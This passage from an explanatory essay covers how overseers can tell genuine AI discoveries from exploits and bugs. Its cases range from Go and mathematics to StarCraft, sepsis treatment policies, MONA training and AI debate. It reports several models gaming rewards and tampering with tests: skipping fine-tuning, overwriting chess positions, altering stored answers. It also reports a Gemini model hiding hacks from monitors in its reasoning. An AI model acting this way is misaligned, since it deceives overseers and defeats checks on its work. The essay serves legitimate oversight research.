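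The objection is right for many novelties. A position that is unfamiliar to people may be familiar to the program, and it is the program's familiarity that matters. Move 37 surprised professionals, but a recent KataGo network rates it a plausible move even before searching. Similar positions have probably come up often in KataGo's self-play, whereas rings are rare in games played by either people or programs. The ring attack is therefore only weak evidence against KataGo's rating of Move 37 or its grades for professionals' opening moves.

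But serious blind spots also occur in normal play. Tseng's team arranged two games between their transformer program and Ryan Li, a professional. In the first, Li chose the Flying Dagger, a notoriously complicated corner opening. The program misplayed it, fell far behind and never recovered. Early versions of KataGo had misplayed the same opening until its developer added positions from it to the training by hand. The transformer's training had left those positions out. For the second game, the team asked Li to avoid the opening, and the program won.

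An opponent can also make a rare position common. Once Pelrine knew about the rings, he created them in game after game. The rarity of a weakness is reassuring only if nobody gains by causing it. An overseer can reasonably assume this when a student uses KataGo to review a game, but not when the program plays for prizes.

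## Cases outside board games: simulators, software, mathematics and medicine

Outside board games, there is often no opponent whose wins would expose a bad strategy, so an overseer needs another way to check it. Mathematics has the best check, because a proof or counterexample is right or wrong no matter how anyone found it. In simulators and software, people can usually work out what a program did if they think to look. Doctors judging an AI's treatment plan may have only the records of patients who were treated differently.

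### Proofs and counterexamples

In July 2026 an AI system helped refute the Jacobian conjecture, a long-standing problem in algebra. The conjecture is about maps that use polynomials to turn one list of complex numbers into another list of the same length. Such a map's Jacobian determinant measures how much the map stretches space around each point. If the determinant is never zero, nearby points always go to different places. The conjecture was that if the determinant is a non-zero constant, the map can be reversed, so no two points go to the same place, however far apart.

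Terence Tao's *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026) gives the map that refutes it. It turns (x, y, z) into three new numbers:

F₁ = (1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy)

F₂ = y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)

F₃ = 2x − 3x²y − x³z

The determinant is −2 everywhere, yet the map sends three different points to (−1/4, 0, 0).

| Point | F₁ | F₂ | F₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0, −1/4) | −1/4 | 0 | 0 |
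| (1, −3/2, 13/2) | −13/16 + 9/16 = −1/4 | −3/2 + 39/8 − 27/8 = 0 | 2 + 9/2 − 13/2 = 0 |
| (−1, 3/2, 13/2) | −13/16 + 9/16 = −1/4 | 3/2 − 39/8 + 27/8 = 0 | −2 − 9/2 + 13/2 = 0 |

Anyone can do this arithmetic by hand, and the determinant takes only routine algebra. The mathematician Levent Alpöge announced the map on 20 July and credited Akhil Mathew with prompting the question and Anthropic's model Claude Fable with work that led to the answer. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026), in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, independently confirmed the counterexample with Isabelle, a program that checks each step of a proof against fixed logical rules.

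The map would still send the three points to the same place if Fable had found it through a bug or a lucky guess. An artifact can't pass this check, so it doesn't matter how rarely such claims are right.

Finding the map was much harder than checking it. For a typical map of this degree, about 1,300 coefficients of the determinant would have to be zero, but each of the three polynomials has only 120 coefficients to adjust. Tao therefore thinks a brute-force search would have been very unlikely to find it.

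Mathematicians could be certain of the result before they understood it. The explanation that came later uses the multiplication of a linear polynomial by a quadratic one, which gives a cubic. If the cubic has three different linear factors A, B and C, three different pairs multiply to give it, namely A × BC, B × AC and C × AB. Tao rebuilt the counterexample from this idea, but still had no fully satisfactory geometric explanation for one of the steps.

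Longer proofs are harder to check. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts in which an internal model reported progress on 372 problems. According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), the company withdrew three of them the next day because of a single sign error. The error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two relied on. The three withdrawals are about 0.4% of the total, but that counts only mistakes found within a day. When several papers share a construction, their agreement adds no evidence that the construction is sound.

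A proof checker such as Isabelle would catch a sign error, but people still have to make sure it is checking the right statement. Suppose someone entered the Jacobian conjecture without requiring the constant determinant to be non-zero. A map that sends every point to zero has a constant determinant of zero and can't be reversed. A program could immediately use this map to refute the faulty version, and the checker would correctly accept the proof. The result would be an artifact of a bad specification, much like the flipped Lego brick.

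A program can also cheat on a checkable problem if it can access the checking software. DeepMind's FunSearch (2023) uses a language model to write and rewrite short programs that construct mathematical objects. The cap set problem is to find as many points as possible in a high-dimensional grid with no three on a line. A computer can quickly check a set of 500 points by examining about 21 million groups of three.

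Alex Novikov, one of the researchers, told Dharna and colleagues about several ways FunSearch had cheated over time. In one case it found where the computer stored the correct answer and altered that answer to make it easier to match. Such a trick raises the score but can't produce a large cap set, and anyone can recheck a finished set with separate software.

The cap sets themselves were valid. The researchers also noticed a symmetry in the code of some high-scoring programs and restricted the search to sets with that symmetry, which soon led to the largest improvement in 20 years to the problem's known lower bound. The same system produced both discoveries and exploits, and a separate check of the finished object was enough to tell them apart.

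### Flaws in the score and flaws in the environment

The designers of a simulator can watch what happens in it, although they have no proof to check. Two of the 26 accounts that Dharna and colleagues collected come from the same set of tasks, which are small battles in the strategy video game StarCraft II. A separate program controls each unit in an army, and the programs have to learn to fight together.

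The first problem was that the score rewarded the programs for damage to enemy units' shields as well as their health. Some units in StarCraft II regain their shields over time, so the programs learned to spare these units until their shields recovered and then attack them again.

Suppose an enemy unit has 50 shield points and 50 health points. Killing it straight away earns 100 points. If the programs let the shields recover four times before killing it, they earn 250 points for the shields (5 × 50) and 50 for the health, or 300 in total. The error is in the reward, since the simulated battle works correctly.

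The second problem appeared in experiments without the extra rewards for damage. Rewards rose during training, and the researchers thought their programs were learning to fight. When they looked at the battles, they saw that the units had left the area the training software controlled. StarCraft's built-in AI then regained control of the units and fought fairly well. The reward was reasonable this time, but the environment let the programs collect it without learning anything about combat. The designers fixed the boundary so that the built-in AI could no longer take over.

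An overseer needs different tests for these two kinds of flaw. A second measure of success can reveal a flawed score. Counting victories instead of damage, for example, would expose the first exploit, because the programs let enemies recover instead of killing them. It wouldn't expose the second, because the built-in AI wins battles. That flaw is in the environment, so the overseer has to change the environment. If the overseer switched off the built-in AI and ran the same programs again, their success would disappear. When it isn't clear whether the score or the environment is at fault, the overseer should try both tests.

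Watching the battles was enough to reveal the second exploit, but watching helps less when a program does something experts believe is impossible.

### A quantum experiment that looked impossible

In 2014 the physicist Mario Krenn wrote a program that designs quantum optics experiments. It randomly combined virtual lasers, beam splitters and other equipment, and a simulator calculated what each arrangement would do to particles of light. The program saved arrangements that produced something interesting so it could use them as parts in later designs.

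Krenn was looking for complex forms of entanglement. If two entangled photons are always both red, both green or both blue, their entanglement has three dimensions. Krenn gave the program two crystals, each able to produce one such pair, and assumed it could reach at most 3 × 3 = 9 dimensions. A week later, the program had found a state with 10.

It was reasonable to suspect a bug, because a program that tries a huge number of arrangements and reports only the impressive ones is very likely to find any error that exaggerates entanglement. Results that break a supposedly absolute limit often come from such errors.

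But the limit came from Krenn's assumption that each crystal would produce one pair of photons, not from a law of physics. In the program's design, either crystal could produce all the photons, and it was impossible to tell from the photons' paths which one had. Quantum mechanics allows the two possibilities to exist together, which provided another way for the photons to be entangled.

After several days of discussion with his supervisor, Anton Zeilinger, Krenn realised that the program had rediscovered a technique from a famous experiment by Leonard Mandel in the early 1990s. Krenn hadn't known about the technique, and nobody had applied it to this kind of entanglement. Because it had already worked in a laboratory, a simulator bug was much less likely. Krenn and colleagues could then extend the idea to other cases by hand, and they published their explanation in 2017.

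They also counted the ways to combine one, two, three and four sources of photon pairs and got 1, 1, 6 and 6,240. The same sequence appears in graph theory, where it counts the ways to divide all the links of a fully connected network into complete pairings. For example, four points have six links, which divide into three complete pairings in only one way. This connection let physicists translate questions about experiments into graph theory and back. Several groups have since observed some of the predicted effects in the laboratory.

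Those observations are the best evidence, because a bug in the simulator can't affect the results of a real experiment. But Krenn already had good evidence before then, because the explanation identified exactly which assumption was wrong and led to new results that people could work out for themselves. If a program appears to do the impossible, an overseer should find out which assumptions the supposed limit depends on before dismissing the result.

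### Software that passes the test without doing the work

Programmers usually check software by running tests, which is risky if an AI can read the tests or interfere with them. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, asked models to speed up a script for fine-tuning (training an existing model further on new data) without changing what the script did. *Reward hacking is becoming more sophisticated and deliberate in frontier LLMs* reports that o1-preview, an early reasoning model from OpenAI, failed several times and then made the script skip fine-tuning altogether. The script instead copied the reference model and added a little random noise, so that the result looked like a newly trained model.

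*Evaluating Nova 2.0 Lite model under Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework* (2026) describes a very similar task, in which the final model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) had to stay close to those of a reference model. The check added up the absolute differences between the two sets of weights. If the reference weights are 0.50, −0.20 and 0.10 and the new ones are 0.51, −0.21 and 0.10, the distance is 0.02.

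This check is good at catching speed-ups that change the result. Amazon's model first failed the check by increasing the number of examples processed at each step, then found a valid solution by trial and error. But because the check covers only the weights, a script with access to the reference model could pass by copying its weights instead of training.

An overseer could expose the copying by running both scripts on new data. A genuine speed-up would produce the same weights as the original script, whereas the copying script would still produce the old model with some noise added. The overseer could also read the script. In another METR test, OpenAI's later model o3 wrote a comment in its code calling its method a "cheating route". But an AI doesn't always leave such a clear sign. Sakana AI built a system to speed up programs for graphics processors, and one of the programs it produced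 reused an answer that the reference program had left in memory instead of calculating its own. Sakana released the system without noticing the exploit, which independent researchers later found.

METR found that o3 tried to reward hack in between 1% and 2% of its attempts at METR's tasks. Exploits that are rare overall can still be common among the best scores. In a hypothetical example, 15 out of 1,000 attempts involve an exploit, and 10 of those produce a very large speed-up. If 20 legitimate attempts do equally well, a third of the very large speed-ups come from exploits.

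When researchers at Palisade asked language models to beat a powerful chess engine, o1-preview and DeepSeek-R1 sometimes replaced the engine or overwrote the position on the board. Gerson and Aditya adapted this experiment to find out when models do this. They tested GPT-5, o3 and Gemini 3 Pro at chess and a larger version of tic-tac-toe.

In the tic-tac-toe experiment, a win earned 10 points and a draw or loss deducted 1. The model first played a practice game, which it could expect to lose. It could spend points on a hint that gave it the best move, so it had an honest way to improve its chances. The models tended to buy hints when they required few points, but increasingly tried to break the game as the number rose. At 11 points per hint, a model that bought one and won would finish on −1, the same as after a loss without hints, and the models almost never bought one.

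Gerson and Aditya divided the number of runs with a hint by the number with either a hint or an attempt to cheat, which leaves out runs in which the model did neither. Two hints, two attempts to cheat and 16 ordinary losses would give 50%, as would ten hints and ten attempts to cheat. The results therefore show which of the two options the models preferred, not how often they cheated. The instructions also told the models to "set the record by getting the highest score you can", which a model could have taken as permission to use any method.

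The models were also more likely to cheat after they had tried and failed. Telling them the task was hard didn't always have the same effect. The model in METR's fine-tuning task had also failed several times. An overseer should therefore look especially carefully at a sudden success on a task the same system has repeatedly failed. In chess, the overseer can replay the recorded moves on a board the model can't change. The moves won't lead to the final board if the model altered the position, and the replies won't look like those of a strong engine if it replaced its opponent.

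### Scoring a treatment policy on past patients

A doctor can't replay a patient's illness with a different treatment. In sepsis, the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. In septic shock, the most dangerous form of sepsis, blood pressure falls so low that doctors give vasopressors, which raise it by narrowing the blood vessels.

In 2018 Matthieu Komorowski and colleagues introduced the AI Clinician, which learned from intensive-care records how to choose doses of vasopressors and intravenous fluids. They reported that mortality was lowest among patients whose doctors had given the doses it recommended. This does not show that the recommended doses saved lives, because doctors' doses may have matched them most often for patients who were easy to treat and would have survived anyway.

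Researchers can also estimate how a new policy would perform by giving each past patient a weight:

w = product, over all decisions, of (probability that the new policy chooses the treatment given) / (probability that doctors choose it).

The estimated survival rate is then the survivors' total weight divided by the total weight of all patients. This method, called weighted importance sampling, gives more influence to patients whose treatment resembled what the new policy would have chosen.

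Very few patient records may count toward the evaluation of a new policy. Suppose each patient needs ten decisions, the policy always prefers one particular treatment, and doctors choose that treatment 60% of the time. The probability that a patient's treatment matches the policy at every step is 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%, so only about six out of 1,000 records have any weight.

In practice, doctors' choices vary from patient to patient, so the six weights may be very unequal. Suppose one patient has a weight of 500 and the other five have 100 each. If the first patient and three of the others survived, the estimated survival rate is 800 / 1,000, or 80%. If the first patient had died, it would be 30%. Statisticians describe this with the effective sample size,

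(sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights),

which is 1,000,000 / 300,000, or about 3.3. The 1,000 records are worth little more than three patients.

The problem gets worse as the policy becomes more unorthodox. If χ² measures how far the policy departs from doctors' usual treatment, much as in the bound by Laidlaw and colleagues, n records provide roughly as much information as n / (1 + χ²) patients.

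Russell Jeter and colleagues (2019) examined the treatments that the AI Clinician recommended for individual patients and questioned whether it had learned the best way to treat sepsis. In guidelines for using reinforcement learning in healthcare, Omer Gottesman and colleagues (2019) asked how much of a large set of records is relevant to the policy being tested. They also asked whether the AI had all the information that influenced the doctors' decisions, and whether it would behave as intended with future patients.

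An evaluation can be wrong even with plenty of records if they leave out important information. Doctors tend to give the highest doses to the sickest patients. If the records don't capture how sick those patients were, high doses will appear to cause deaths. Weighting can't correct this, because researchers can calculate how likely doctors were to choose each dose only from what the records contain.

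### The vasopressin study

In *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock*, Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues (2025) studied when doctors should add a second drug, vasopressin, for patients already receiving norepinephrine, the usual first choice. This problem is narrower than the AI Clinician's because it involves only one treatment decision, so the treatment past patients received is more likely to match the policy.

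According to HealthManagement's summary, *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock* trained a model on records of 3,608 patients from five California hospitals. It then tested the model on 628 other patients from California and 10,217 from 227 hospitals across the United States, using weighted importance sampling and a second statistical method. Lesnick's JournalFeed review lists the main differences between the model and the doctors.

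| | Model | Doctors |
|---|---|---|
| Patients given vasopressin | 87% | 31% |
| Median time after the start of shock | 4 hours | 5 hours |
| Norepinephrine dose at that point (µg/kg/min) | 0.20 | 0.37 |

Patients whose treatment agreed with the model had 0.81 times the odds of dying in hospital (95% confidence interval 0.73 to 0.91). If 40% of patients would otherwise die, the odds are 0.40 / 0.60 = 0.67. Multiplying by 0.81 gives odds of 0.54, or a death rate of about 35%.

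The norepinephrine dose at which the model starts vasopressin is only slightly unorthodox. *Optimizing Timing and Dose of Starting Norepinephrine and Vasopressin in Septic Shock* explains that guidelines recommend adding vasopressin at a norepinephrine dose of about 0.25 to 0.50, and that patients in an earlier trial started it at a median of 0.16. The model departs much further from normal practice in how many patients it would treat. If it recommends vasopressin for 87% of patients and doctors gave it to 31%, the two can agree on at most 44% of patients (31% treated and 13% untreated), even ignoring timing.

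In *ABC'S of AI*, Murray, Bauer and colleagues (2026) use the study to show clinicians how to appraise such work. They praise its testing in several independent sets of records but find several weaknesses. One is the reward, which subtracted 20 points for a death and added 1 point for each reduction in norepinephrine. In principle, 21 reductions could outweigh a death, just as small rewards for progress led the Lego robot to the wrong behavior. This could have distorted what the model learned, but it matters less for the final result because the study's team judged the policy by deaths in hospital, not by the reward.

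The model also based its decisions on 14 measurements of the patient's current state. It could not distinguish between two patients with the same measurements, even if one was recovering and the other was getting worse. Murray and colleagues suggest adding recent trends and earlier treatments.

Murray and colleagues also object to the simple rules that the team compared with the model. One rule started vasopressin only when the norepinephrine dose exceeded 0.7, well above what the guidelines suggest, so it was a weak comparison. They would have preferred a threshold of 0.25, or a start six hours after the onset of shock. If one of those rules did as well as the model, the useful finding would be that doctors should start vasopressin earlier, which they could do without an AI.

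The most serious doubt concerns what the records leave out. They didn't capture which antibiotics patients received at first or whether doctors had brought the source of infection under control. If doctors who started vasopressin early also tended to do these things well, vasopressin could get the credit for their other work. The study's E-value measures how strong such a hidden factor would have to be:

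E = R + √(R × (R − 1)).

R is the size of the effect as a ratio of risks, expressed as a number above 1. For a common outcome, statisticians approximate it by the square root of the odds ratio, which here is √0.81 = 0.90, so R = 1 / 0.90 = 1.11. The formula gives 1.46, the value Murray and colleagues cite. A hidden factor associated with both vasopressin and survival by a ratio of 1.46 each could explain the whole effect. Good early care could plausibly be such a factor.

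In earlier randomized trials of vasopressin and similar drugs, the combined risk of death was 0.95 times the risk without the drug, with a confidence interval of 0.87 to 1.04. The fall from 40% to 35% in the example above is a ratio of about 0.88, just inside that interval, so the model's estimate is optimistic but doesn't contradict the trials. Those trials also didn't use the model to choose patients and timing, so a larger benefit than they found is possible.

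Rimawi (2025), in *When to Press on Vasopressin in Septic Shock Patients*, offers a different explanation for why early treatment looks better. Patients who started vasopressin at higher norepinephrine doses died more often, but Rimawi attributes this to how ill they already were, not to the exact timing. Patients need more norepinephrine as they get worse, so a late start may be a sign of severe illness rather than a cause of death.

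Lesnick found the study fascinating but didn't plan to change practice without better data. In CHEST Physician's *Study shows earlier vasopressin initiation for sepsis reduced in-hospital mortality*, the critical care specialist Natalie Achamallah said the study doesn't show that reinforcement learning makes these decisions better than clinicians do.

A randomized trial can deal with the hidden factors. *Protocol and Statistical Analysis Plan for the Vasopressin for Septic Shock Pragmatic* describes one, called VASSPR, that compares adding vasopressin when the total vasopressor dose reaches the equivalent of 0.1 µg/kg/min of norepinephrine with waiting until it reaches 0.4. Each hospital follows one strategy for a time and then switches to the other. Chance determines which strategy a hospital follows at any time, so differences in antibiotics or other care should balance out. Doctors can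 still depart from the threshold when they think a patient needs it, which will make any difference between the strategies look smaller.

VASSPR tests an early start, not the model. If the lower threshold saves lives, the result will support the general direction of the model's advice, but doctors could follow a fixed threshold without a computer. If it doesn't, the model might still be right about which patients benefit, but the case for its policy would be much weaker. To find out whether the policy is a discovery, researchers would have to randomly assign hospitals to follow either the model or a simple rule for starting early.

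## Training an AI to use only strategies its overseers understand

Many overseers can't test a strange plan the way doctors can test a treatment in a randomized trial. For cases where people can't tell a discovery from an exploit, Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind propose training the program so that it gains nothing by learning plans its overseers don't understand. They call this method MONA, short for myopic optimization with non-myopic approval.

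In a shorter account of the method, Farquhar and colleagues compare the strategies that people can evaluate to the area under a spotlight. Overseers can only guess whether a strategy outside the light is good, as with AlphaGo's Move 37. Other researchers try to widen the light by helping overseers judge more strategies, whereas MONA removes the program's incentive to leave it.

### How MONA changes the objective

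MONA targets only reward hacks that take more than one step. A chatbot that flatters its user to get a high rating is hacking in one step, because a single reply earns the reward. A multi-step hack needs at least two actions that earn the high reward together but not separately. The first action may look harmless but disable the check that would have caught the second.

| Training | At step t, training favours the action with the highest average value of |
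|---|---|
| Ordinary | r(sₜ, aₜ) + γ r(sₜ₊₁, aₜ₊₁) + γ² r(sₜ₊₂, aₜ₊₂) + … |
| MONA | rᴵ(sₜ, aₜ) + rᴬ(sₜ, aₜ) |

Here sₜ is the situation at step t, aₜ is the action, and r is the reward. The factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets the weight given to later rewards. In MONA's objective, rᴵ is the immediate reward and rᴬ is approval, the overseer's estimate of how much the action will help later. Ordinary training counts the rewards from every later step, whereas MONA counts only the current step's reward and approval, so the program can learn a long plan only if the overseer approves of each step in it.

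Suppose a program runs a factory for two days. Its only reward is the output that a sensor records on the second day, and γ is 1. On the first day, the program can service the machines, recalibrate the sensor so that it reads too high, or rearrange the machines in a way that no engineer understands but that actually raises output. The overseer sees no harm in recalibrating and no point in rearranging, and expects both to help less than servicing.

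| First-day action | Overseer's approval | Sensor reading on day 2 | True output on day 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Service the machines | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Recalibrate the sensor | 4 | 10 | 3 |
| Rearrange the machines | 4 | 9 | 9 |

Ordinary training favours recalibrating, because that leads to the highest reading. MONA favours servicing, which has the highest approval on the first day. MONA avoids the exploit even though the overseer never recognised it as one, but it misses the rearrangement, which would have raised output by half. Adding approval to ordinary training wouldn't help in this example, because the totals would be 12, 14 and 13, with recalibrating still the highest.

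### What the incentive theorem guarantees

Farquhar and colleagues prove a theorem about a program's incentives when it acts. They draw a diagram with arrows from causes to effects, and say that a program has an incentive to control something if a path of arrows runs from its action, through that thing, to a reward that counts in its objective. Under ordinary training, such paths run through every later situation and reward, but under MONA they run only through the current situation, the immediate reward and the approval. So on the first day in the factory, a program trained with MONA has no incentive to influence the second day's sensor reading.

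The theorem describes what training rewards, but a program may still do something else. It could stumble into a multi-step hack because each step looked good to the overseer. It could also have learned goals that differ from its reward, then take a step that commits it to pursuing them later. The team says these possibilities prevent a straightforward proof that MONA rules out any particular class of hacks.

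The program also keeps its incentive to make the current step look better than it is. A reader of the team's shorter account worried that a program trained this way to use a computer would learn actions that impress its judges but accomplish nothing. Rohin Shah, a member of the team, replied that an overseer might mistakenly approve a click on the wrong link, but would then approve going back. That is a good answer for mistakes the program can undo, but for others, the steps have to be small enough that none can do unacceptable damage. The team admits that nobody knows how small that is for a program far more capable than people.

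### Easy tests and a blocked camera

The team first tried MONA on programming tasks with two steps. In the first, Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google language model, read a problem description and wrote ten tests, each pairing an input with the expected output. Another copy of the model scored the tests for correctness, but not for how much of the problem they covered. In the second step, the first copy wrote a solution and earned up to 1 point for the share of its own tests that the solution passed. The score for the tests counted a tenth as much.

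One problem asks whether a triangle has at least two equal sides. A model could write ten correct tests that all have the answer "yes", then a solution that answers "yes" for every triangle. With ordinary training, the model learned to write easy tests of this kind. It earned more reward than the model trained with MONA, but its solutions did worse on the 10 to 20 hidden tests for each problem.

The team ran each method ten times with the same rewards, so this is good evidence that the short horizon made the difference. Models trained with MONA also tried easy tests, but these brought no extra reward in the first step, so training didn't reinforce them. The experiment was limited, though. Its plans had only two steps, and the researchers had told the model to act as a bad programmer so that it had room to improve, which probably affected the strategies it tried. MONA also didn't discourage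 a one-step hack, in which the solution lists the ten test inputs and their expected answers. Some models tried this, and the team relied on a penalty for long programs to remove its advantage.

In the second experiment, a program moves around a small grid and is meant to push one box into a hole. It earns 1 point for each box that goes in and loses 0.01 points per move. A camera monitors the hole, and the episode ends when it detects a box falling in. If the program blocks the camera first, it can push in a second box and earn another point. A 10-move plan that follows the intended rules would earn 0.90 points, while a 30-move plan that blocks the camera and pushes in two boxes would earn 1.70.

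*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) compares three versions of the program. The first two rows of the table come from data that Farquhar's team released, and the third from Heath's experiment.

| Training | Blocked the camera and scored twice | Did the task as intended |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA, perfect approval | 0.0% | 99.9% |
| MONA, learned approval | 0.0% | 11.9% |

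The researchers calculated "perfect" approval from a policy they already knew behaved as intended. The overseer was therefore always right, so the second row is weak evidence of how well MONA would work with human overseers.

Farquhar's team also added random errors to the approval. Programs that looked only one step ahead then did the intended task less consistently, but looking further ahead helped. Even with large errors, the team could find a horizon (how far ahead the programs looked) that gave good performance without hacking. When the horizon was too long, the programs blocked the camera again. The researchers could see this, but an overseer who can't recognise the exploit wouldn't know that the horizon was too long. Random errors are also easier to tolerate than consistent ones, which a program can learn to exploit.

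Heath replaced the perfect overseer with two simple classifiers. One estimates how likely an action is to be part of the intended behaviour, the other how likely it is to be part of a hack, and the difference between the two estimates serves as approval. The best program never hacked, but it failed at the task most of the time, and Heath notes that a program that fails at everything has no opportunity to hack. It was trained for only 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment, and Heath ran most settings only once. The third row therefore doesn't show whether learned approval can work. In practice, the second classifier would need labelled examples of hacking, which an overseer who can't recognise hacking doesn't have.

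### Why approval must not depend on results

In an experiment with loan applications, ordinary training taught a model to use forbidden information without alerting a monitor. MONA didn't, unless approval depended on the decisions that followed. The same problem can arise in the factory example. If the overseer waits for the second day's sensor reading before giving approval, recalibrating gets an approval of 10, so MONA favours it too. Asking better forecasters can have the same effect, because traders in a prediction market who knew about the recalibration would correctly predict a reading of 10.

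The safest approval comes from an overseer who asks whether the action would help them finish the task themselves. This is very restrictive, because people can often evaluate a plan they couldn't have produced or carried out. Farquhar and colleagues therefore expect it will often be better for the overseer to predict how useful the action will be if the program carries on, without looking at what it does next. An overseer who lets every plan run to the end in the real world and rewards the result has recreated ordinary training.

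The rule against using results applies during training, not when checking the finished program. The hidden programming tests measured results and were informative because neither method had trained on them.

### The good strategies that MONA loses

MONA doesn't limit a program to human ability. If the approval for an action equals the result that an expert would achieve after it, a program that maximises MONA's objective does at least as well as the expert from every situation. It can compare all the options at every step, while the expert might act out of habit. It could also propose a new strategy and explain it well enough for the overseer to approve.

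But Farquhar and colleagues concede that Move 37 would be "difficult, if not impossible" to achieve with MONA, because people didn't foresee what the move would do. In Go, giving up such moves would gain little, since the reward is correct. Elsewhere, whether to give up strategies that nobody understands depends on how many of them are good and how much harm the others do.

The earlier invented example had 20 genuine discoveries and 80 artifacts. If the overseer can't tell them apart, and each discovery gains 5 units while each artifact loses 1, allowing all of them gains 100 − 80 = 20 units. If each artifact instead loses 10 units, allowing all of them loses 700, so allowing none is much better.

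In 2025 the team judged that AI systems could still do only limited harm, so they advised developers to increase monitoring for reward hacking instead of using MONA. They made an exception for developers who can't tolerate even rare hidden failures and don't trust monitoring to catch them.

### Critics and debates

An overseer with a good enough test can allow some strategies that people can't understand. The independent test in the earlier example passes 18 of the 20 discoveries and 8 of the 80 artifacts. Even if each artifact loses 10 units, allowing only the strategies that pass gains 90 units from the discoveries and loses 80 from the artifacts, a net gain of 10. Researchers hope that AI critics can provide such tests where people can't judge a strategy unaided.

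The most encouraging recent result comes from *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026). One AI proposed a solution to a programming problem or a logic puzzle, a critic agreed or disagreed with it, and a weaker AI judged whether the solution was correct. The researchers could check these verdicts automatically, and they compared them with those of judges who heard only the proposer defend its solution.

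The critic improved the verdicts in three of the five combinations of models, where judges accepted wrong solutions 7 to 10 percentage points less often and rejected correct ones about as often as before. A single critique provided most of the benefit, and further rounds of argument made no measurable difference. Suppose a judge working without a critic would accept 90% of the discoveries in the invented example and 40% of the artifacts. If a critic cuts that 40% to 30%, the probability that an accepted strategy is genuine rises from 36% to 43%. This is a useful gain, but the independent test reached 69%.

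Elasky and colleagues found that the critic helped only when it was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and the judge checked its claims instead of just summarising them. Neither condition held in the two combinations where the critic didn't help, though the team cautions that five combinations are too few to establish a rule. A critic helps most when it gives the judge something it can check, such as an input that makes a program fail.

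The first condition may be hard to meet for strategies beyond human ability. KataGo wrongly evaluated its rings of stones as safe, and a critic trained through the same kind of self-play would probably have made the same error.

Results with human judges are more modest. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports five experiments with a total of 507 judges who weren't experts in the subjects. Judges chose between a true and a false statement about an unfamiliar development in science or technology, read a debate in which two copies of the language model Claude Opus 4.5 defended opposite answers, and then chose again. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. It didn't rise when a single AI argued for one answer and the judge could ask it questions.

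Random guessing would be right 50% of the time, so individual judges remained unreliable even though the debates corrected many false beliefs. A weighted vote among several judges did better, with accuracy rising from 45.8% to 65.3%. Results with AI judges were mixed. In one setting, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4% but lowered Claude Sonnet 4's from 85.3% to 79.0%, although the drop could be chance.

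*Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) proposes that AIs cooperate instead of competing, by reducing their disagreement to simpler points that a weaker judge can check. This could help with a long plan if the disagreement comes down to a few facts. It would help less with a chess sacrifice that depends on dozens of small details.

In both debate experiments, the AIs had not trained against the judges they were trying to convince. Such training could make a judge less reliable, because arguments that exploit the judge's mistakes would also earn reward. Carro and colleagues cite mixed findings from 2026. Kenton and colleagues found less reward hacking after training with debate than after standard training on an AI's feedback. Wells and colleagues found that training with debate improved accuracy in mathematics, but that the debaters also learned to exploit the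 judge.

### The program's own explanation

An overseer can also read the reasoning that many language models write before they answer. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes how Google accidentally made this reasoning less reliable as evidence in one training run. A penalty for taking shortcuts also affected what the model wrote in its reasoning, so the model could avoid the penalty by not mentioning the shortcuts.

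Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, but signs of hacking in its solutions became 26% more common. The share of hacks that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

Suppose the model hacked 100 times at the start and the number of hacks also rose by 26%. It would have mentioned 89 of its 100 hacks at the start and 80 of its 126 hacks at the end. An overseer who counted only the hacks mentioned in the reasoning would have concluded that hacking was declining.

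This was a small run and not part of any production model. But in a similar run where the penalty did not take the reasoning into account, mentions of hacks stayed about as frequent as before, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the change. The absence of any admission of cheating is only weak evidence that a strategy is a real discovery, and it is weaker still if training has penalised such admissions.

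Farquhar and colleagues compare training against a weak monitor to using a weak antibiotic, which leaves the resistant bacteria alive. MONA might not have prevented what happened at Google, though, because a model that writes its reasoning and its answer in the same step can hide a hack within that step. An explanation is safer evidence if the overseer can test it without trusting the model, as with AlphaZero's queen sacrifice.

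### What would favour one approach over the other

The case for MONA is strongest when a program is far more capable than its overseers, can do irreversible harm, and can influence the measurements that would reveal that harm. Even with good critics, an overseer of such a program would have to catch every serious exploit. MONA would remove much of the program's incentive to look for exploits, without requiring the overseer to recognise them.

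The case for critics and debates is strongest when people can check a strategy piece by piece, because an overseer can then accept a strategy that nobody would have approved in advance. A Go player who saw no point in Move 37 could still follow an engine's main line, try other replies, and judge the resulting positions. If critics could help people check strategies outside games this way, banning everything unfamiliar would rule out good ideas and add little safety.

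Developers can also combine a critic with MONA. The critic can help the overseer decide which steps to approve, provided that it judges the plan and not its results. Farquhar and colleagues recommend combining MONA with better oversight because MONA does not prevent single-step hacks.

None of these experiments trained one copy of a program with MONA and another copy on the verdicts of judges assisted by critics. A useful comparison would need to do this on tasks where the researchers know the true result but the judges don't, and where both exploits and surprising good strategies are available. The researchers would then compare the two copies' true results.

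The most important measurement would be how many artifacts get past the assisted judges as training continues. In the invented example, where each artifact loses 10 units, the test gains 10 units overall when it passes 8 of the 80 artifacts. If the program learned to get two more past the test, it would lose 10 units overall, and MONA would be the better choice. If few artifacts got past the judges even after long training, and programs trained with MONA still did the intended task as rarely as Heath's did, the evidence would favour critics.
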